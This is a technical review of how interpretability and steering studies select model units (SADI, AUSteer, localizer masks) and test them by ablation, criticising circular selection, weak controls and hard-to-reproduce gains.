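Ranking all units together assumes that scores from different layers are comparable. This is reasonable for t-values but not for raw activation differences, which tend to grow with depth and so fill the mask with units from late layers. A per-layer quota removes this bias, but it assumes that every layer is equally involved in the task, and a layer with no relevant units will contribute 41 irrelevant ones. A compromise is to divide each raw difference by the typical difference in its layer and then rank all units together, which lets the number per layer vary.

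With t-values, counting the selected units in each layer is an easy check for noise, because noise alone would select about 41 units from every layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their theory-of-mind units were spread more widely over the layers than their language units, and suggest that the small number of stories might be the reason. An even spread could also come from an ability that really involves many layers, so it is a reason to collect more data before drawing conclusions.

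For hidden-state coordinates, the size of the mask can also be misleading. A mask with 1,310 entries might contain 1,310 different coordinates or as few as 41, because the same coordinate can be selected after each of the 32 layers. Reporting the number of distinct coordinates would remove this ambiguity.

### What the mask discards

Whatever the rule, turning scores into ones and zeros loses the sign of each difference. Suppose one unit's activation rises from 1 on negative examples to 3 on positive ones, and another's falls from 3 to 1. A rule based on absolute differences gives both units a 1. Doubling both activations on a new negative input then moves the first unit from 1 to 2, closer to its value on positive examples, but moves the second from 3 to 6, further from its value on positive examples.

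The mask also discards the size of each difference, so units with differences of 5.0 and 1.0 count equally if the mask keeps both. Wang, Yang and Peng tested a version of SADI that restores sign and size by adding the stored differences of the selected heads. It did worse than ordinary SADI on all five tasks they tried, but it also stopped adapting to the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restoring sign and size.

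Finally, the mask doesn't show whether there was a clear gap at the threshold. Consider two sets of scores, each with a mask of three units:

- 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, then 0.3 and 0.2
- 5.0, 1.02, 1.01, then 1.00 and 0.99

Both produce a mask that keeps three units, but only the first has a natural cutoff. With the second, a slightly different sample of examples could easily have led the mask to keep other units.

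When a mask selects from all of a model's units, hundreds may score close to the threshold. If 131,072 t-values followed a standard bell curve, the 1% threshold would be about 2.33, and about 310 of the 1,310 selected units would be within 0.1 of it. The sampling error of a single t-value is about 1, so chance would largely determine which of these units were selected. Real scores are more spread out, and the overlap of 63 to 95% between halves of the grammar data shows that most units selected there are well above the threshold or differ very consistently. But publishing the scores just above and below the threshold would take one line and let readers judge how much the selection depends on chance.

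### SADI's search over K and strength

Besides K, SADI has a strength setting, which controls how far it scales the selected units. For attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wang, Yang and Peng tried five values of K with five strengths on each of four tasks: COPA, TriviaQA, StoryCloze (choosing the right ending to a short story) and SST2 (judging whether a film review is positive or negative). The table shows how accuracy varied with K at the best strength for each task.

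| Task | Best strength | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 35 | 78.80 | 0.00 | 28.00 | 27.00 | 31.60 |
| StoryCloze | 70 | 13.96 | 10.12 | 79.75 | 74.39 | 72.80 |
| SST2 | 5 | 91.38 | 87.48 | 92.20 | 92.20 | 91.16 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 44.00 | 38.10 | 27.20 | 19.30 | 0.20 |

No setting works for every task. COPA's best combination, two heads at a strength of 35, scores 0.05% on SST2. The researchers also tried different ranges of strengths for different tasks, from 5 to 25 for TriviaQA and from 40 to 80 for StoryCloze, so they must have had some idea beforehand of which strengths would suit each task. For COPA and TriviaQA, the best number of heads (K) is the smallest they tried, and one head might do better.

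COPA questions have two options, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Zero accuracy most likely means that the model has stopped naming either option. Scaling the two highest-scoring heads works, but scaling the third and fourth as well ruins the output.

On StoryCloze, keeping the top two heads or the top four reduces accuracy to well below chance, but adding the fifth and sixth raises it to the best result in the sweep. If a larger activation difference meant that a head was more useful for the task, we wouldn't expect the top four heads to lower accuracy and the next two to raise it. The heads evidently interact, and a ranking that scores each head separately can't account for that.

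SADI never changes the model's weights, and Wang, Yang and Peng describe it as needing no additional training. It does require choosing K and the strength, and they recommend searching for the best values on each task's validation set, which requires questions with known answers. A search like the one for COPA, with 25 settings and 500 questions, means marking 12,500 answers. When they report that 150 pairs are enough for COPA, they are counting only the examples that determine the mask.

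SADI's settings were tuned for each task, while fine-tuning used a single learning rate for three epochs. This affects the comparison between them, since both methods learn from labelled examples. Someone with only 150 labelled examples would have to divide them between building the mask and choosing the settings. If 50 were used to choose the settings, an accuracy near 78% would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to distinguish settings whose scores differ by only a point or two.

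### Circular selection

Selection is circular when a researcher uses the same data to choose the units, or the number of units K, and to measure the result. A value of K can look good by chance as easily as a unit can. Brain-imaging researchers also call this circularity double dipping, and Fedorenko and colleagues avoided it by setting aside part of each scan.

Selecting units and measuring them on the same examples inflates the result. If no unit truly differs between the two sets of examples, the t-values average zero, but the top 1% average about 2.7. Those units would show a highly consistent difference on these examples that would disappear on new ones.

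Two of the studies largely avoid the problem when they choose units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues built each mask from 500 sentence pairs and measured the effect of ablation on the other 500. AlKhamissi and colleagues went further and tested their language units on benchmarks unrelated to the localizer. Both groups also report results for several shares of units instead of picking the share with the best result.

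SADI's results are harder to defend on this point, because Wang, Yang and Peng probably chose K and the strength on the test questions. In each of the four sweeps, the highest accuracy matches the accuracy that the paper reports for SADI on that task to two decimal places, and the second-highest is within one percentage point of it. If they had chosen the settings on separate validation data, those settings would have had to turn out to give the best of 25 test results in all four sweeps.

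The resulting inflation is probably a couple of points at most. If five settings had a true accuracy of 77% on COPA and their errors on 500 questions were independent, the best of the five would score about 2.2 points too high on average. In practice the settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is smaller. That is well short of SADI's 6.4-point lead over a random choice of heads on COPA. But that lead is a fair measure only if the strength was tuned separately for the random masks, since a strength that suits one set of heads can ruin the output with another.

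Some of the questions used to build SADI's masks also seem to be in its test sets. Its list of datasets shows 817 questions for identifying units on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 817 for testing. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions in total, so the two sets contain the same questions. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the list shows 12,178 of each. MMLU has 15,908 questions in its main splits, so at least 8,448 must be in both sets, unless the questions for the mask came from the roughly 100,000 extra training questions distributed with MMLU.

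Using the same questions to choose and test units isn't necessarily circular. In cross-validation, a researcher chooses units on one half of the questions, tests them on the other half, and then swaps the halves. Every question counts toward both the selection and test totals, but no mask is tested on the questions used to build it. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether a study did this or tested its mask on the same questions used to build it.

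For attention heads, reuse would probably do little harm, because the mask depends on an average over hundreds of questions and a handful of heads can't store the answers. One result for hidden-state coordinates is more suspicious. SADI raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 33.41% to 67.07%, but the combined score for truth and informativeness on open-ended answers fell from 66.50 to 25.38. Wang, Yang and Peng suggest that hidden states may be particularly sensitive to the multiple-choice format. The mask came from multiple-choice data, so it may also reflect a regularity in how TruthfulQA's correct answers are worded. A held-out half of TruthfulQA would have the same regularity, so a proper test would need questions from another source.

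Circularity can also enter through the choice of benchmarks. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured ablation only on benchmarks where the intact model did better than chance, which left 19 to 24 of 36 for each model. This is reasonable, since ablation can't damage an ability the model doesn't have. But a model may have beaten chance on some benchmarks through luck, and almost any disturbance would then tend to lower its score. Comparing the selected units with a control set avoids this bias, because both start from the same intact score. For theory of mind, the estimated effect of ablating the selected units was 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model when compared with the intact model, but only 0.06 when compared with ablating the control units. Much of the gap may come from removing any units at all. They could remove the bias by using half of each benchmark's questions to decide whether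 to include it and the other half to measure the damage.

### What to report about a threshold

Since no rule identifies the right number of units to keep (K), researchers should report results over a range of K and compare each mask with random masks of the same size. For Llama-2-7B, they could start at about 40 units and keep doubling until the selected units no longer have a larger effect than random ones. In a steering experiment, they should tune the steering strength separately for the selected and random masks at each K.

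The researcher should split the data into three parts, using one to score the units, one to choose K and the strength, and one for a single final test. If there are too few examples for this, the researcher can fix K in advance or use cross-validation, as long as they choose K separately within each round.

For each K, the report should also give the overlap between masks from separate samples and the overlap expected by chance. Chance overlap grows with mask size, since two random masks share on average 1% of their units if each keeps 1% of the model's units, and 30% if each keeps 30%. An overlap of 30% is therefore far above chance for the smaller masks but not for the larger ones.

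Kryvosheieva and colleagues come closest to this standard. They compared selected units with random units at three shares, measured the damage on held-out sentence pairs, and checked the overlap between halves at each share. But the jump from 1% to 5% is large. Over that range, the damage from random ablation rises from less than 2 points to nearly 13, and the results don't show where the gap between selected and random units begins to shrink.

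## Scaling the selected units to steer the model

SADI uses its mask to enlarge the selected activations while the model runs. If $A$ is the list of activations on the current input, $M$ is the mask and $\delta$ is the strength, the new activations are

$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The rule multiplies the activation of every unit marked 1 by $1+\delta$ and leaves the other units as they are.

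Suppose the mask selects units A and C from the invented example above. Unit A's activation was reliably higher on the positive examples, by an average of 1.0, and unit C's was reliably lower, by an average of 2.0. On a new input, units A to D have activations of 2, 50, −3 and 1. With a strength of 0.5, the rule multiplies the activations of A and C by 1.5, which gives 3, 50, −4.5 and 1.

Both changes are in the right direction, since A rises and C falls, as they did on the positive examples. But if C's activation had been +3, the same rule would have raised it to 4.5, away from the positive examples, because the mask does not store the sign of C's difference. Scaling changes a unit's activation by $\delta a_u$, where $a_u$ is its current activation. With a positive strength $\delta$, this is the right direction only if $a_u$ has the same sign as the unit's mean difference $d_u$.

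Scaling also can't switch on an inactive unit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after right answers and 0 after wrong ones, which would give it a high score under most rules. If its activation is 0 on a question the model is about to get wrong, multiplying it by any factor leaves it at 0.

SADI builds its mask from activations at the end of an answer but steers the model before it has answered. A unit that responds when the model has just read a correct answer won't necessarily help the model produce one, so only experiments can show whether scaling that unit is useful.

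### Scaling compared with a fixed vector

The alternative is to add the stored differences of the selected units:

$$A' = A + \delta\,(D \odot M)$$

Here $D$ is the list of mean differences. With the same mask and strength, A goes from 2 to 2.5 and C from −3 to −4. If C's activation had been +3, it would fall to 2, which is the right direction. The fixed rule moves a unit in the direction of its mean difference by the same amount on every input.

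In *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, Wang, Yang and Peng object to fixed vectors because these do not depend on what the current input means. A fixed vector may point in a very different direction from the input's activations, which they argue can harm the model's predictions. Scaling is meant to avoid this by starting from the input's activations.

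This is partly true for attention heads. SADI multiplies all 128 numbers in a selected head by the same factor, so the head's vector gets longer without turning. The combined output of all the heads in that layer does turn, however, because the selected head now outweighs the others. If the selected units hold a share $p$ of a vector's squared length, the angle $\theta$ between the old vector and the new one is given by

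$$\cos\theta = \frac{1 + \delta p}{\sqrt{1 + (2\delta + \delta^2)\,p}}$$

If one of a layer's 32 heads is selected and holds 1/32 of the combined output's squared length, a strength of 0.5 turns that output by about 5 degrees. The best strength for COPA was 35, which makes the selected heads' output 36 times larger and would turn the combined output in this example by about 71 degrees. The same formula applies to hidden-state coordinates, where scaling preserves the sign of each coordinate but not the direction of the whole vector.

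Scaling did better than adding the stored differences in Wang, Yang and Peng's comparison. This is unlikely to be because scaling preserves the direction of a layer's output, since strong scaling can change that direction a lot.

### Accuracy with masked heads

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SADI worked best with masks over attention heads. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 64.85% for the unmodified model, 68.42% with Contrastive Activation Addition, and 70.08% with SADI. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, gave much higher accuracy than either method.

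SADI scores 1.66 points higher than Contrastive Activation Addition, but the two methods differ in both the mask and the scaling, so either could be responsible for the lead.

The gains also varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. SADI added 14.7 points on StoryCloze and 8.0 on COPA, but only 2.1 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. On BoolQ it raised accuracy from 70.52% to 74.35%, slightly below the 74.98% that Feng and colleagues list for Contrastive Activation Addition on the same model.

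### How much random heads contribute

Wang, Yang and Peng also scaled randomly chosen heads to check whether the choice of heads matters. The last column of the table gives the improvement from random heads divided by the improvement from selected ones.

| Task | Unmodified model | Random heads | Selected heads | Share of the gain from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 70.80 | 72.40 | 78.80 | 20% |
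| StoryCloze | 65.06 | 71.87 | 79.75 | 46% |
| Winogrande | 50.91 | 52.88 | 53.04 | 92% |

The Winogrande results give no evidence that the selection helped. Selected and random heads differed by two correct answers out of 1,267 questions. Random heads scored slightly higher than Contrastive Activation Addition (52.64%) and Inference-Time Intervention (52.80%), but all of these scores are too close to rank the methods. They are also only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

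The selection does seem to matter on the other two tasks. On COPA, scaling random heads let the model answer eight more of the 500 questions correctly, which could easily be chance, while scaling the selected heads added 40. On StoryCloze, the selected heads beat random ones by almost eight points, but scaling random heads still gave nearly half the improvement over the unmodified model that scaling the selected heads did.

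It isn't clear why scaling random heads improves the choice of a story's ending by seven points. It may change how the model answers rather than how well it understands the story. The zero scores in SADI's sweep suggest that an answer naming neither option counts as wrong. If the unmodified model sometimes gives such answers, any change that makes it name an option more often will raise its score. Alternatively, the model may tend to choose whichever option comes first, and scaling random heads may weaken that tendency. Reporting how often the model names each option, and how often it names neither, would test both explanations.

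A random control also needs many draws. The best setting for StoryCloze uses six of the model's 1,024 heads, and one random set of six may have a very different effect from another. Scaling a harmful head can ruin the output, so a single unlucky draw would make the selected heads look better than they are, and a lucky one would make them look worse.

Even on COPA and StoryCloze, the advantage over random heads shows only that scaling up the selected heads improves the answers. A head scaled to 36 times its normal size may affect the output in ways it never does in ordinary use, and the unmodified model might rely on entirely different heads.

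### Failures with hidden-state masks

SADI is much less reliable when the mask selects hidden-state coordinates. In Mistral, a hidden-state mask reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 71.80% to 49.43%, which is lower than the roughly 62% that always answering "yes" would score.

TruthfulQA gave the contradictory results described earlier, and head masks show the opposite pattern:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | Truthful and informative free answers |
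|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 33.41 | 66.50 |
| Hidden-state mask | 67.07 | 25.38 |
| Head mask | 35.90 | 76.58 |

Head masks hardly change the multiple-choice score, but they raise the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on free answers by ten points. The share of truthful answers rises from 66.83% to 77.72%, while the share of informative answers falls by only one point. Inference-Time Intervention reaches almost the same combined score with more truthful answers (94.49%) but fewer informative ones (80.55%).

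The multiple-choice score is based on the probabilities that the model assigns to ready-made answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. When it writes a free answer, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and a disturbance can build up. A hidden-state mask could therefore help the model rank true answers above false ones and still leave it unable to write a good answer. A researcher who ran only the multiple-choice test would conclude that the mask had doubled the model's truthfulness.

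Repeated scaling may make the problem worse. If the mask selects the same coordinate after five successive layers, each step enlarges a value that the previous steps have already enlarged. With a strength of 0.5, the original value would end up 7.6 times as large, apart from anything the layers add.

### Later tests of SADI

Later papers have used SADI as a baseline. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with six multiple-choice tasks. Feng and colleagues ran it on two newer models with three commonsense tasks and two sets of arithmetic problems. *ExpertSteer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with SADI, ran it on three models with nine benchmarks in medicine, finance and mathematics.

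The table compares these averages with the original result. CAA stands for Contrastive Activation Addition.

| Model and tests | Unmodified | CAA | SADI | Gain from SADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original seven tasks | 64.85 | 68.42 | 70.08 | +5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, six tasks | 65.1 | 66.8 | 66.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, five tasks | 78.21 | 81.11 | 82.05 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, five tasks | 78.64 | 80.63 | 80.80 | +2.2 |
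| Llama-3.1-8B, nine benchmarks | 49.80 | 42.94 | 51.91 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, nine benchmarks | 56.74 | 52.72 | 56.52 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b, nine benchmarks | 35.42 | 34.52 | 35.67 | +0.3 |

SADI usually helps a little, but no later gain is as large as the original one. It does better than Contrastive Activation Addition in every comparison except the one by Cheng and colleagues. On the nine specialist benchmarks, much of this lead comes from avoiding the accuracy losses that Contrastive Activation Addition causes. For example, Contrastive Activation Addition reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.8% to 55.2%, while accuracy with SADI was 87.0%.

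An average gain can also come mostly from one task. Gemma2-9B gained 15 points on COPA, more than three-quarters of its total improvement over the five tasks. Its gains on the other four ranged from 0.15 to 2.28 points.

The result on Llama-2-7B-Chat is the hardest to reconcile with the original SADI paper, because the model and several of the tasks are the same. Cheng and colleagues found that SADI gained 0.3 points on StoryCloze, where the original paper reported 14.7, and 1.0 on COPA instead of 8.0. The tasks had plenty of room for improvement, since Cheng and colleagues' own method, which steers heads along directions learned by classifiers, reached 93.5% on StoryCloze and 90.0% on COPA.

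The prompts or the scoring must have differed between the two sets of experiments, though, because the unmodified model scored 60.2% on StoryCloze for Cheng and colleagues and 65.06% in the original. SADI is also very sensitive to its settings, and a search that missed the right combination of heads and strength could easily yield almost no improvement. That would explain the disagreement, but it would also mean SADI's large gains are hard for others to reproduce.

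Some published results that look like replications are probably copies, so they add no evidence. Cheng and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores for SADI match the original paper's to two decimal places, and Feng and colleagues mark their commonsense results for Llama-2-7B-Chat as taken from earlier work.

Fine-tuning's advantage also varied by subject on the specialist benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat SADI in medicine and finance on all three models, but made all three worse in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score fell from 51.43% to 46.17% with fine-tuning and rose to 52.62% with SADI. Fine-tuning can teach a model facts it lacks, which scaling its existing activations can't do, but it can also damage skills the model already has.

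### The cost to other abilities

Steering that raises the score on the target task may lower scores on other tasks. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards four targets: truthful answers, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. They then tested the steered model on unrelated tasks in instruction following (IFBench), science (ARC-Challenge), common sense (HellaSwag) and mathematics (GSM8K), and averaged each test's scores over the four targets.

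| Test | Unmodified | SADI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, free answers (a steering target) | 46.1 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| IFBench | 26.2 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 58.8 | 27.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 58.6 | 14.0 |

SADI improved truthfulness by almost 30 points and lost an average of 14 points on the unrelated tests. Contrastive Activation Addition achieved about the same truthfulness but lost an average of 39 points on those tests. SADI did less harm, but its 17-point loss in mathematics is still a serious drawback for a steering method.

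These losses are probably larger than they need to be. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to give the best result on the steering target, without considering the unrelated tests. A weaker setting would have preserved more of the model's other abilities. They also say they applied attention-head methods to every head in every layer. If they did this with SADI, they removed its mask, and the losses reflect scaling in general more than SADI's selection of a few heads.

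Their own method adds a vector to a head's queries (the numbers that determine which earlier tokens it attends to). They ranked heads by how much steering would draw attention away from the tokens the model relied on. Steering the top heads on this ranking changed behaviour more than steering the heads that best distinguished positive from negative examples, but it also harmed other abilities more.

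### Restoring the sign

Feng and colleagues developed AUSteer, a successor to SADI that restores the sign of each unit's difference and gives each unit its own strength. It selects at most 100 individual numbers, while SADI scales whole heads.

AUSteer scores a unit by how consistently its activation differs in the same direction across pairs. The score is the larger of $r^+$, the share of pairs in which the activation is higher on the positive example, and $r^-$, the share in which it is lower. In the invented example, units A and C score 1 because their differences always have the same sign. Unit B scores only 2/3, despite having the largest mean difference. The score does not depend on the size of the activations, so units in late layers do not automatically score higher.

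AUSteer multiplies each selected activation by $1 + \alpha r^+$ if it was usually higher on positive examples, and by $1 - \alpha r^-$ if it was usually lower, where $\alpha$ is the overall strength. This partly solves the problem with signs but creates a new one. The table shows what each rule does at a strength of 0.5 to unit C, which should go down.

| Rule | C starts at +3 | C starts at −3 |
|---|---|---|
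| SADI | 4.5 (wrong direction) | −4.5 (right) |
| AUSteer | 1.5 (right) | −1.5 (wrong direction) |
| Fixed vector | 2 (right) | −4 (right) |

AUSteer shrinks C's activation towards zero, which lowers a positive number but raises a negative one. To get both cases right while still adapting to the input, a rule could use the size of the current activation and the sign of the stored difference:

$$a_u' = a_u + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(d_u)\,|a_u|$$

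This would take C from +3 to 1.5 and from −3 to −4.5.

On Gemma2-9B, Feng and colleagues tested each part of AUSteer by replacing it with a simpler version. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.21 |
| Random units | 79.08 |
| Units with the largest activation differences | 83.12 |
| Fixed vector instead of scaling | 82.05 |
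| Same strength for every unit | 83.04 |
| Full AUSteer | 83.96 |

This is better evidence for selecting units by activation difference than SADI's own control. Random units give only 15% of AUSteer's improvement, while units chosen by activation difference give 85%. So random disturbance can't explain most of the gain on this model, unless the random units needed a different strength than they were given. The consistency score improves on the simple difference by less than a point.

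Of the two simpler versions that kept AUSteer's selection of units, the fixed vector was less accurate, even though it always moves a unit in the right direction. Perhaps the selected activations seldom have the sign that makes AUSteer move them in the wrong direction. Or moving units towards their values on positive examples may not be what improves the answers. Feng and colleagues report that promoting useful units works better than suppressing unhelpful ones, which suggests that amplification itself may matter.

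### Graded strengths

Other methods replace the ones and zeros with graded strengths, so that some units change more than others. In an early example published in 2024, Suau and colleagues reduced toxic output by dampening neurons in proportion to how well each distinguished toxic text from other text.

*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) combines a threshold with graded, signed weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. At each layer, the method compares sentences in the target language with their equivalents in other languages and keeps the k features with the largest absolute differences. It weights each selected feature by its signed difference, and the autoencoder converts the weighted features into a vector to add to the hidden state. As with the fixed-vector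 rule, this vector doesn't adapt to the input, but the method selects and weights features instead of the model's own coordinates.

The strength can also vary from one token to the next. SADI's change depends on the size of the current activations, but SADI has no way of recognising an input that needs no steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that decides how much steering each token receives:

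$$t' = (1 - h(t))\,t + h(t)\,T(t)$$

Here $t$ is the hidden state at one token, $T(t)$ is its steered version, and $h(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The gate is a small classifier for each layer, which the researchers train to distinguish text that shows the unwanted behaviour from a control set of neutral text. If $T$ is SADI's rule, the equation simplifies to

$$t' = t + h(t)\,\delta\,(t \odot M)$$

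so the gate simply reduces the strength on tokens that don't need steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that adding the gate to existing steering methods gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's other abilities. It might also reduce the losses in mathematics and science that Luo and colleagues measured, provided that the control set includes questions of that kind.

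Cheng and colleagues use a similar gate while the model is writing an answer. Classifiers on the selected heads estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. If it passes a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with steering, at a strength proportional to the probability. This raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 66.50 to 80.56, but without the deletion the score was 62.11, lower than the unmodified model's. Using the same strength for every answer that needed steering instead raised the combined score to 82.08 but lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 48.71% to 42.96%.

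## Removing the selected units to test whether the task needs them

If a model relies on a unit for a task, removing that unit should make the model do worse. Ablation therefore tests this reliance more directly than steering, which can't show which units the unmodified model relies on.

### Three ways to remove a unit

To remove a unit, the researcher replaces its activation with a number that doesn't depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, copies the unit's activation from a run on a different input.

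The choice of method matters most for units whose activations are usually far from zero. Suppose a unit's activation is 10.5 after grammatical sentences and 9.5 after ungrammatical ones. The table shows what each method does to this unit's activation on a grammatical sentence.

| Method | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10.5 |
| Mean ablation | 10.0 | −0.5 |
| Activation copied from the ungrammatical version | 9.5 | −1.0 |

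If the model fails after zero ablation, later layers may have relied on the unit's steady value of about 10 without using the one-point difference that put the unit in the mask. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant.

The researcher therefore has to choose those inputs carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt tests where it handles the language of the text.

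Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. If a unit's activation is +5 on half the inputs and −5 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 0, a value it never takes, while resample ablation sets it to +5 or −5. With resample ablation, the researcher averages the effects over many such replacements, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends.

Localizer studies mostly use zero ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues added what they call mean ablation as a check on their grammar results. They averaged the activations of all units in all layers and set every ablated unit to that one number, rather than to the unit's own mean. In five of their seven models this overall mean is almost exactly zero, so the check repeats zero ablation and, as expected, the two sets of results correlate at 0.988 or higher in those models.

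The results did change in the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over all seven models, ablating the selected units with this method lowered accuracy by 7.88 points and ablating random units lowered it by 5.82, compared with 7.61 and 1.68 under zero ablation. The gap therefore shrank from about 6 points to 2. Since five models should have hardly changed, most of the extra drop from ablating random units probably came from GPT2-XL and Gemma. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would better test whether the model uses the grammatical difference.

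### Comparing the loss with a control

Removing any large enough set of units does some damage, so the test is whether the selected units do more damage than an equally large control set. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express this as a single number:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{selected removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

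Llama-2-7B's accuracy on BLiMP was 85.6% when intact, 56.0% without its language units (the top 1% of units) and 84.5% without a random 1%. Its necessity score is (84.5 − 56.0)/85.6, or 0.33. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the score couldn't go much above 0.4. Dividing the same difference by the intact model's margin over guessing gives 0.80, which is easier to compare across benchmarks.

The choice of control units can make the test easier or harder to pass. Most studies draw them at random from the whole model, often only three or four times. If the selected units are mostly in the last layers, a random set will usually contain more units from earlier layers, where damage has more layers to pass through. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) avoids this difference by drawing as many random neurons from each layer as the mask contains there. Other studies use the lowest-ranked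 units, which makes sense only if a low rank means that a unit doesn't respond to the contrast.

Units that respond consistently to a task can still have a small necessity score. Li and Subramani selected attention heads and whole MLP blocks by their estimated effect on the answer. On a Boolean logic task, this method selected the same components in example after example, yet removing them did little more harm than removing random ones.

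### Necessary and sufficient units

A set of units is necessary if the model fails at the task without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with that set alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two units, A and B, that feed a third. To test sufficiency, they run the model on an input where it gives the wrong answer and replace one unit's activation with its activation from an input where the model gives the right answer.

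| How the task uses A and B | Remove A | Remove A and B | Restore only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | fails | fails | still fails |
| Either one is enough | still works | fails | works |

In the second row, removing A has no effect even though A contributes to the task in the intact model. Ablating the whole mask at once avoids this problem if the mask contains both units, but if it contains only A, then A will wrongly appear unimportant.

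Real models have such redundancy, since some attention heads contribute to a task only after a researcher disables the heads that usually perform it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *The Hydra Effect* found that this compensation makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation would then show only about 30% of what the original heads do, which is usually still enough to detect.

Redundancy can also hide nearly all of the effect of removing units. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined neurons in BERT, an older language model, that help a classifier recognise machine-written text from BERT's activations. The researchers selected between 53 and 92 of 9,216 neurons and replaced their activations with averages. For five of six text generators, the classifier lost at most 0.11 points of accuracy, hardly more than when random neurons were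 replaced. Thousands of other neurons carried much the same information. For the sixth generator it lost 1.06 points, so even there it depended only slightly on the selected neurons.

Testing sufficiency in a language model requires removing almost everything else. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for six neurons, spread over six layers, that make "an" agree with a following vowel. The test has three steps:

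1. Set the six neurons to zero and measure how far the probabilities for the next word move. A large shift, compared with zeroing six random neurons, means they are necessary.
2. Restore them and set the other MLP neurons in that range of layers to zero, apart from a few that are active on nearly every input. If the probabilities hardly move, the six are sufficient.
3. Set the six to zero as well. If the probabilities still hardly moved, the model wouldn't need the MLP neurons in those layers for this prediction, and step 2 would prove nothing.

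The six neurons were both necessary and sufficient, though only within those layers, since attention and all other layers kept working. The localizer studies below test only necessity, because their masks select about 1% of the hidden-state coordinates, and a model without the other 99% would be unlikely to produce coherent text.

### Language units

The clearest positive result is for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units their language localizer selected in ten models, then tested the models on BLiMP, SyntaxGym (30 tests of syntax) and GLUE (eight broader tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review). The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten models.

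| Benchmark | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Random 0.125% | Top 1% removed | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| All three | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered performance by 12 points on average, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) were 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for the random ones. The loss at 0.125% ranged from 1.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 24.3 in Gemma-2B, but at 1% every model lost at least 12 points, far more than with random units.

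Within GLUE, ablation lowered performance much more on judging sentence acceptability and sentiment than on two inference tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units. But five of the ten models averaged only 45 to 51% on GLUE before any ablation, so some of them may already have been too weak on the harder tasks for ablation to lower their scores much.

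These results show that the models depend on the selected units, but not that the units are specialised for language. After losing 1% of its units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", and other models produced similar nonsense. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't do any task presented in words, so the experiment did not separate language from reasoning as studies of patients with brain damage have. The result is also compatible with the earlier objection that a few outlier units caused the collapse.

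### Grammar units

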